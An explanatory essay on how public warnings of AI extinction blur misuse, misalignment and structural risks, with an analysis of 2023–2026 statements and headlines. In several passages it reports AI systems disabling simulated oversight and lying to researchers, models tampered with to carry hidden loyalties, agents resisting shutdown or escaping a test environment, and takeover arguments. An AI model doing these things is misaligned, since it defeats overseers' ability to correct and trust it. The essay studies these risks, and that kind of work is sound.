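# How talk of AI extinction merges misuse, misalignment and structural risks

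## Misuse, misalignment and structural risk, and how each relates to extinction

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity appears in various wordings in newspapers, open letters and opinion polls, but it doesn't specify how this would happen. People who study the dangers of AI may mean any of at least four threats by it. Someone might use an AI system to help make a biological weapon. AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision, might pursue goals that nobody intended. A small group might use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. A government might use AI to watch its people, steer their opinions and suppress opposition.

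Extinction framing presents AI risk by its worst outcome, the end of humanity, without saying what would cause it. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. Researchers commonly sort threat models into categories, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risk among them. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives, competition or the distribution of power, with no single culprit or malfunction.

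### The four threats

Bioweapon uplift is the added ability that AI gives someone trying to make a biological weapon. The intent to kill comes from a person or group, and the AI system only answers their questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces the chain in general terms. A developer releases a system with biological capabilities, a malicious actor uses it to help design and produce a biological agent and then releases the agent, and people fall ill and die. Chin found no credible claim, as of 2025, that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to such a weapon. The worry was that it made steps on known routes easier.

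The most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a recent trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier trials, which had few participants and used older models, found small effects or none. It is uncertain how far the newer result applies to a real attack, because a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult laboratory work.

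In misalignment, the AI system itself causes the harm and no human intends it. Bengio and colleagues write that this can happen because developers give a system a goal that only approximates what they want, or because the system learns the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. The dangerous outcome of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. This requires a system that can evade oversight and is disposed to do so, and someone must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do damage.

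Bengio and colleagues report laboratory cases of the kind of behaviour this chain needs. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements when researchers confronted them. Because the instruction pushed the models hard, the result is better evidence of what they can do under pressure than of what they tend to do unprompted. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They also reported that the length of task agents could handle alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

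Power concentration means that a small group gains control over a state, an economy or the world that others can no longer check. The likely actors are people already close to the technology or the state. They act on purpose, and the AI system obeys them. Rulers have always needed other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even autocrats need some popular support or acquiescence. A group whose AI systems can do that work needs fewer willing helpers, so a refusal by soldiers or officials is no longer an effective check. An AI-enabled coup would be the extreme case.

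There is less evidence for this threat. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some worry that an individual or small group could tamper with a highly capable model in this way to gain covert influence over its behaviour. Nobody has established that such tampering is feasible in practice, and other researchers expect security measures to prevent it. The experiments cover one possible means of taking power and don't test whether anyone could carry out the rest of a takeover.

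In authoritarian manipulation, a government uses AI to stay in power. AI makes it easier to read what people write, identify who meets whom and send each person a message that fits their prejudices. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a loop in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance and control, until democratic institutions weaken. Direct coercion becomes less necessary as this happens, because people change their behaviour when they merely believe someone is watching.

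Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments. Real influence campaigns now use AI, though they describe such use as "not yet widespread". This evidence concerns covert campaigns, including foreign interference, and provides little information about a government's control over its own population, which is the threat at issue.

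### Extinction and existential risk

Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Existential risk is a wider term, which Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, applies to outcomes that bring either extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth and also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A world dictatorship that never fell would satisfy both definitions, even if its subjects lived, worked and raised children. It would not satisfy either if it fell after forty years, because the loss of potential would not be permanent.

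Chin uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) shows that both those who warn of existential risk and their critics switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", often without defining any of them. The paper acknowledges that philosophers use "existential risk" in a broader sense that includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias, but proposes to understand it primarily as the risk of extinction because extinction dominates the present discussion. This narrower usage would be clearer, but permanent tyranny would need another name, and debates about existential risk would largely exclude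 power concentration and authoritarian manipulation.

### Which threats could kill everyone

Researchers most often link literal extinction to misaligned agents. Chin traces six catastrophic risks from hazard to harm and gives "human extinction" as the consequence of only one, a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the consequence given is mass injury and loss of lives.

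Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the argument for an AI takeover. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do. Almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal; philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that can improve itself might quickly become far more capable than humans. People would then notice that its goals were wrong, try to correct it, and fail. A sceptic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one premise. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite do so because they think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find extinction plausible. Chin objects that proponents seldom describe the physical steps by which everyone would die, and instead argue that death is the default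 result once a superintelligence exists.

Whether AI-assisted bioweapons could cause extinction without a misaligned AI is disputed. Swoboda and colleagues count accidents and misuse, with biological and chemical weapons as the main concern, as one of two pathways that the extinction literature generally discusses. AI might help create pathogens that are deadlier, more transmissible and harder to treat than natural ones, and might put them within reach of small groups or even individuals. But to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach and kill isolated populations too, and few attackers would want it to. Chin's historical precedent is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others, although the perpetrator had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. That case sets no upper limit for a contagious agent, but it does show that possessing a pathogen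 is far from enough to cause extinction.

Power concentration and authoritarian manipulation could not kill everyone on their own, because the rulers would survive and usually want subjects. Either threat could still be existential in Ord's sense if the regime became permanent, and either could contribute to extinction indirectly, such as through a war or the careless release of a misaligned system. However, Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and tended to collapse when they failed to support basic human needs. If AI systems did the work, a regime could neglect its population without weakening itself.

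### Accidents, misuse and structure

In early 2019, most writers divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division was too narrow. In their account, misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, from a self-driving car that misreads the road to the failure of an energy grid. Both perspectives focus on the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, which is only the last step in what is often a long causal chain.

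Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of the First World War. One prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, is that interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to the war's outbreak and scale. If it is right, the railways contributed to great harm even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective for such effects and compared it with the study of avalanches, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving.

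AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and existing pressures can shape AI. If better sensors and data analysis let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, both have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of existing pressures shaping AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

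Much of the literature has since replaced "accident" with narrower terms. One scheme that Chin cites divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which separates a system with the wrong goal from one that makes a mistake. The newest international assessment, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use comprises criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions comprise unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and the assessment discusses two, effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy.

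The four threats fit these schemes unevenly:

| Threat | Place in the 2019 division | Place in the 2026 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon uplift | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Misaligned agents | Accident | Malfunctions, under loss of control |
| Power concentration | Misuse if a group seizes power; structure if markets come to favour a few large firms | No section of its own; a box on tampering in the section on cyberattacks |
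| Authoritarian manipulation | Misuse by a government; structure where cheap data collection erodes privacy | Malicious use, under influence and manipulation |

The 2026 categories make power concentration easy to miss, although the Indian minister's foreword to the same review lists it among the subjects covered. Loss of control is split between two categories. The review's section on it deals with active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote assigns passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, partly to the section on human autonomy.

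### Catastrophe without a takeover

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI, the second of which describes how structural risks could threaten survival. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Ord similarly wrote that an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change follows the same pattern, since individually minor emissions may together cause irreversible change.

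Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario combines two of the four threats, bioweapon uplift and authoritarian manipulation, and shows that a threat can contribute to an existential catastrophe without being able to cause one by itself. It has no probabilities attached and gives no reason to expect these particular events. Chin offers a real precedent, the "flash crash" of May 2010. Markets had become dependent on trading algorithms over a period of years, and automated trading then helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values in under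 half an hour, though most of that value came back.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states broadly serve human wants, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People keep these systems in line by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because the systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI replaces human workers, money stops flowing mainly to people, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The loss of human influence in one sphere then spreads to the others, since companies with growing economic power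 can use it to shape policy and opinion.

In this account, no AI system needs to plot anything, and each may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. They distinguish two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may remain prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but no longer direct where resources go. Like permanent tyranny, this would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-driven industry outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and this could end in extinction.

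One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI lose out to those who do not, and that the means of resistance, such as elections and public debate, also weaken. This answer is convincing for a single firm or country but less so for a coordinated response, which they call hard without showing it to be impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The assumption looks weaker for Kasirzadeh's version, since a society whose economy and institutions are failing may be unable to keep building better AI.

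Gradual disempowerment also fits awkwardly with the usual meaning of "loss of control". According to Chin and colleagues, most people who use the phrase mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system, and few define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The definition describes the gradual scenario well, but it also covers many everyday failures, so it is less useful for distinguishing a catastrophe.

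### Cases that belong to more than one category

Suppose two firms race to release a powerful agent, and one cuts its safety tests short and releases a misaligned system. The last step is a misalignment failure, but it follows from a management decision made in a market where firms lose out by delaying. The Uber crash followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Bengio and colleagues expect similar pressure on those who deploy AI, who may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

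A misaligned system could also use a pathogen, as it usually does in takeover stories. In the fictional scenario from which Chin builds the chain for sudden loss of control, the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. People fear the same kind of weapon from terrorists, but here the attacker and its reasons are different. A poll respondent who thinks of an engineered pandemic and another who thinks of a rogue AI may therefore be imagining the same deaths.

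Someone might also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it, as Bengio and colleagues note. The system would then be outside human control while still following a person's instructions. Similarly, a model that has been tampered with to make it secretly loyal to one executive is misaligned from its users' point of view but aligned from the executive's. Chin's historical analogue for a sudden AI takeover is the Chilean coup of 1973, a seizure of power by humans.

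Cases like these lie behind the sharpest criticism of the older pair of terms, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), which asked other researchers to stop making the distinction without caveats ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, because it suggests an event nobody could foresee, and that "misuse" suggests someone who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger expects instead that people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He later said that he objected more to treating the two words as an exhaustive pair than to either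 word alone.

The argument that followed was partly about the connotations of "accident" and "structural". The researcher John Wentworth associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it sounds as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers makes people think more care would solve the problem, when incentives push developers to take less.

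Other replies addressed the substance. Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes from one that does so because they wished it. He reported that newcomers tend to assume he means deliberate killing, even after repeated correction. Rob Bensinger defended the underlying concepts as natural. In the hard case of a would-be dictator who fails to align the AI, he would classify the result as an accident, because the dictator's wishes had no effect on the outcome. Byrnes then gave a case that fits neither label, in which two countries at war each direct a powerful AI to win, and the two systems together kill everyone. Neither system malfunctioned, and neither side need have been a "bad actor". Byrnes concluded that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from advanced AI, which was Krueger's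 main contention, but he still insisted that intended and unintended behaviour differ.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that Krueger recommends as a primer, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a third category. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, which is a problem for Krueger's claim about the "large majority". The weaker claim that incentives are an important cause in most of the scenarios is easier to defend. In a later comment, the essay's author preferred to drop the categories and ask how much malice, incompetence and incentives each contributed. That discussion also used a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. The scale describes Krueger's reckless developer better than either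 of the words he attacked.

The causes overlap, but the actors remain distinct. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest identifying them by asking whose change of behaviour would have lowered the risk. For a bioweapon attack, that is the attacker or whoever gave the attacker access. For a misaligned agent, it is the developer who trained and released it. For a junta or a surveillance state, it is the leaders who give orders and the officials who carry them out. In a race between firms, or in gradual disempowerment, restraint by one company changes little because a competitor takes its place, so the relevant actors are those able to bind all the competitors. When a misaligned system releases a pathogen, both the developer and the people who guard against epidemics had a chance to prevent the deaths.

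## How statements and news headlines merge the threats

A researcher who worries about one of these threats usually has a threat model and a view on how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. These details tend to drop out as the worry reaches a wider audience. For example, a researcher might expect a company to build an AI system that designs its own successor, and fear that within ten years humans will be unable to correct the successor and most people will die. When she drafts a public statement with colleagues, she leaves out how this would happen, because some of them expect it to happen differently. An editor writing a dozen-word headline keeps the outcome and perhaps a probability. People who share the headline repeat only the outcome, "AI could kill us all", which fits a fear of engineered plagues as well as it fits hers.

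Statements and headlines can merge the threats without anyone being dishonest. People who draft joint statements want signatures, editors have little space and compete for readers, and most readers remember the frightening part. The details can also disappear at different stages. In May 2023, the organisers of a joint statement left out how AI might cause extinction before any journalist saw the text. In September 2026, two researchers indicated which threat they meant, but many headline writers left it out.

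### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It listed this risk alongside other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Experts in pandemics, climate, nuclear disarmament and philosophy also signed, as did Bill Gates and the musician Grimes.

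David Krueger, who also objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter in order to draw a broader consensus. Each added clause would have given someone a reason not to sign. An expert on pandemics who feared terrorists with AI might not have signed a sentence that blamed misaligned agents, and a sentence about terrorists would have put off many machine-learning researchers. The sentence also leaves out structural risk, which Krueger himself thinks accounts for most existential risk from AI.

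The sentence was also easier to sign because it called the risk a global priority without committing anyone to a specific measure. An open letter published shortly before had called for a pause on large AI experiments, and a company chief could hardly sign that and then carry on as usual. The organisers explained in an accompanying text that they also wanted to make it easier for people to speak up about extreme risks from AI. For this purpose, a long list of respected names was more useful than an agreed account of how the disaster would happen.

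By that standard the statement did well. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully", and reporters asked the White House press secretary about it. But signing showed only that a person agreed with the sentence, which left room for disagreement about how severe the risk was. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed, wrote on his blog within days that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as saying that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk worth taking seriously. The sentence allows that reading because pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people without killing everyone. So the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many signatories thought extinction was a real possibility.

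The comparison with pandemics also treats them as a separate risk from AI, although a pandemic that someone started with AI's help would belong to both categories.

The organisers did have particular threats in mind. The following month Dan Hendrycks, who heads the centre, and two colleagues published a long overview of catastrophic AI risks under four headings: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use covered bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents, and AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. The AI race was competition that pushes countries and companies to rush development and hand control to AI systems. It could lead to automated warfare that escalates before anyone has time to intervene. Organisational risks were accidents, leaks and thefts at the developers themselves, and rogue AIs were systems that people could no longer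 control. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed different remedies for different headings. For malicious use, they suggested better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. The 22-word statement included neither the four headings nor the remedies.

It is unclear which of these dangers the word "extinction" was meant to cover. When the centre released the statement, Hendrycks listed bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as important and urgent risks in addition to extinction, and argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Malicious use is separate from the extinction risk in that list, but in the overview it is one of four sources of catastrophe. A signatory who feared bioterrorism could have found support in the organisers' own words for reading the statement as including it or as leaving it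 out.

Many critics questioned the signatories' motives or argued that speculative dangers would distract from known ones. The statement also didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so nobody could argue for or against it without first deciding on a cause. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, objected to elevating the risk of AI agency, meaning AI systems acting on their own. The statement doesn't mention agency, so she had to infer it from the signatories' reputations. She had good grounds to do so, since several of the best-known signatories had been warning about this risk.

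The statement left journalists little detail to remove. *The New York Times* headline, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", stayed close to the text but turned a recommendation about priorities into a claim about AI. *The Washington Post* went further and put the risk "on par with nukes". The statement used the word "alongside", which lists AI with nuclear war but doesn't imply that the two risks are equally large.

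### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reproduced his posts. In his most widely shared line, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" that before the decade is out the technology "could kill us all". He gave no probability, and he was describing his colleagues' beliefs.

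The rest of the thread makes it fairly clear that Coxon feared misaligned AI and loss of control. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", and he asked other researchers whether they wanted to begin training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He did not mention terrorists, dictators or governments using AI against their citizens.

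Much of the thread is about structural risk. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that this was "more specific than the summary suggests". Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he had not called it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making the decision alone.

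He also named two measures. One was an agreement between American AI companies on the pace of development, which he thought had become more viable since the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The other was a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which he thought might be needed to prevent a global race. He didn't explain in the thread how a superintelligence that nobody understands would lead to everyone's death, a gap that Chin found in most arguments of this kind.

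Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Newport quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and he personally put the probability above 10 per cent "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he also wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising when AI builds a smarter version of itself, which he said was happening faster than he and others had expected.

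So Hubinger, too, meant misalignment in systems that do not exist yet. Taken alone, his sentence giving the probability covers any way AI might kill everyone, and he may have included some chance of misuse, but the next sentence, about alignment, makes that reading less natural. Like Coxon, he did not explain the last steps. A BBC report reprinted in Nairobi Law Monthly noted that he "did not spell out how" he thought AI systems could attack humanity.

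Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. The words in brackets broaden the claim enough to cover outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. The three researchers also gave different time frames. The end of the decade is about 2030, Hubinger's next decade runs to 2036, and Marks's "next few years" has no definite end.

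### What the headlines kept

Hubinger's figure was easier to put in a headline than Coxon's argument about competition, and several outlets used it in theirs. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) included the figure and the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* added the ten-year timeframe, and a joke below the headline compared the odds to those of the New York Jets football team, calling them "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds".

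Other outlets changed the claim. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than". Its summary mentioned that current risks are low, but made the estimate depend on a lack of "proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's reply to Coxon does not contain. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's name and date, which neither man had done. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, so applying the same probability to four made the claim stronger. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* confused the two men and presented Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, as a former employee.

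Some headlines included no number. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gave only the outcome. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) was unusual in naming a cause, the AI race, which was the one Coxon had given.

| Text | Probability | Time span | Who gives the warning | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's posts | None | End of the decade | Coxon, on what AI developers believe | Race to a superintelligence nobody understands |
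| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | Next decade | Hubinger | Unsolved alignment of superintelligence |
| CBS News headline | More than 10% | None | Anthropic researcher | None |
| Tom's Hardware headline | More than 10% | 10 years | Anthropic safety researcher | None |
| Maxwell's headline | 10% | 10 years | Anthropic researcher | None |
| Chen's headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon | None |
| Briefly News headline | More than 10% | None | Former Anthropic employee | None |
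| Axios headline | None | None | Anthropic insiders | None |
| TechSpot headline | None | None | Anthropic researcher | The AI race |

These headlines are not a random sample, so they show that a headline can leave out the cause but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would require a systematic sample of coverage, with separate counts of the headlines and the article texts that name a cause.

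Articles often named the cause that their headlines left out. Axios wrote of "out-of-control AI" in its first sentence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained near the top that Coxon feared self-improving models could become too powerful for humans to control. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described a concern about the technology's "potential to elude human control". People who saw only the headlines in a feed did not learn which threat was at issue.

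The need for brevity explains part of this, but "elude human control" is only three words and would fit in most headlines. Competition for attention probably explains the rest. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says "fear sells" because fear is the simplest story and the one people can't look away from. Its author thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and would rather debate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks. Even so, he gave Hubinger credit for writing "kill all humans", since people who talk about existential risk often mean very different things. Hubinger had at least been exact about severity, and headline writers mostly kept that detail.

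### Coverage that separated the threats

A few days into the story, Axios tried to explain what people in the industry feared. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* called "doom" a "catch-all for several paths to catastrophe" and distinguished three. People might use AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI might improve AI faster than anyone could understand or contain. Readers learn much more from these three paths than from the bare number, although the list leaves out power concentration and authoritarian manipulation.

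Axios offered the list as an explanation of warnings that Coxon and Hubinger had just given, but neither of them had mentioned misuse. A reader could reasonably conclude that Hubinger's 10 per cent was partly about terrorists. Listing the possible meanings of "doom" doesn't establish which one a particular person meant. To find that out, a reporter has to go back to the original posts or ask.

An earlier Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), began with two broad paths, humans weaponising powerful AI and humans losing control of it, but merged them a few lines later. It said a single "rogue AI" might develop biological or chemical weapons "for nefarious actors", cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. An AI system that makes weapons for a malicious group is obeying someone, so it is odd to call it rogue. The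 explainer also attributed the centralisation of power to the AI, although most people would associate it with a human ruler. The article was more careful about severity, explaining that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Axios published a headline that named no cause, a text that named loss of control, and two explainers that divided the threats differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Coxon, summed up his thread as "the broad view that the tech could end humanity". That phrase omits both the race and superintelligence, and is about as general as the 2023 statement.

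### How the phrase spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew roughly 1 million views in two days. Sharma's warning was at least as vague as Coxon's, so vagueness alone doesn't explain why Coxon's spread further. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near them, and people already angry at the industry were readier to believe the worst of it.

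Lichtenberg also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is no evidence for or against his claim. The concept helps explain why the details stay missing, since each new mention makes the phrase more familiar without adding anything about the cause.

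News outlets also sometimes turned related claims into claims about extinction when they repeated them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die". Semafor quoted the last phrase and presented Christiano as backing a warning of "potential human extinction". It left out his first condition, and a disaster that kills most people is not extinction. Similarly, Lichtenberg's article gives Geoffrey Hinton's well-known figure of 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, while an Axios article gives it as the chance of human extinction.

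Nine days after Coxon's resignation, the summary line of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) also left out the names. It attributed the view to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", who believed that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". The decade could be Coxon's, which ends around 2030, or Hubinger's, which ends in 2036.

When a warning doesn't name a cause, readers supply one. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the AI companies, decided that Hubinger was "really referring to" a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, have hacking tools, and use models with the guardrails removed, like those behind that summer's cyberattacks. Newport's "obvious solution" was for Anthropic and OpenAI to stop building such agents, at almost no cost to their revenue. But Hubinger had called the risk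 from present models low, and he was worried about AI that improves itself. Newport's proposal may be good, but it addresses a different threat from the one Hubinger described.

The journalist Emily Forlini wanted more detail for another reason. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post was vague, with no proof and no examples that regulators could act on, such as a project to shut down or legislation to pass. She also quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who expected such generalities to produce "terrible policy". Forlini's complaint is partly unfair, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* mentioned that ban in the summary under its headline, so the information was available to other outlets.

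Most of what Forlini asked for, such as emails, screenshots and names, would be evidence that the companies had behaved badly. That evidence need not explain how a superintelligence would kill anyone, and Coxon could have set out a full threat model without revealing any company secrets. Forlini did see one advantage in Coxon's lack of detail, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they do not feel they have to prove everything first. The organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped for much the same effect.

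### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement opens with a list of concerns that includes economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and possibly human extinction. The signatories then ask for one measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

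This statement is more specific than the 2023 sentence. It lists extinction as one of several outcomes, some of which people would survive. The signatories also name the technology they fear, superintelligence, where the earlier statement had only "AI". But they don't say who or what would cause each harm, or how. Loss of freedom, for example, could be caused by a government that owns a superintelligence or by the superintelligence itself.

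People with different fears could sign the 2025 statement because a ban on superintelligence would address all of them, as long as superintelligence is the source. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, did not sign a text that would have stopped what their companies were trying to build. The ban also covers less than the list of concerns suggests, because it would do little to stop someone from using an existing model to help make a biological weapon, or a government from watching its citizens with the software it already has.

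## What a single probability of doom adds together

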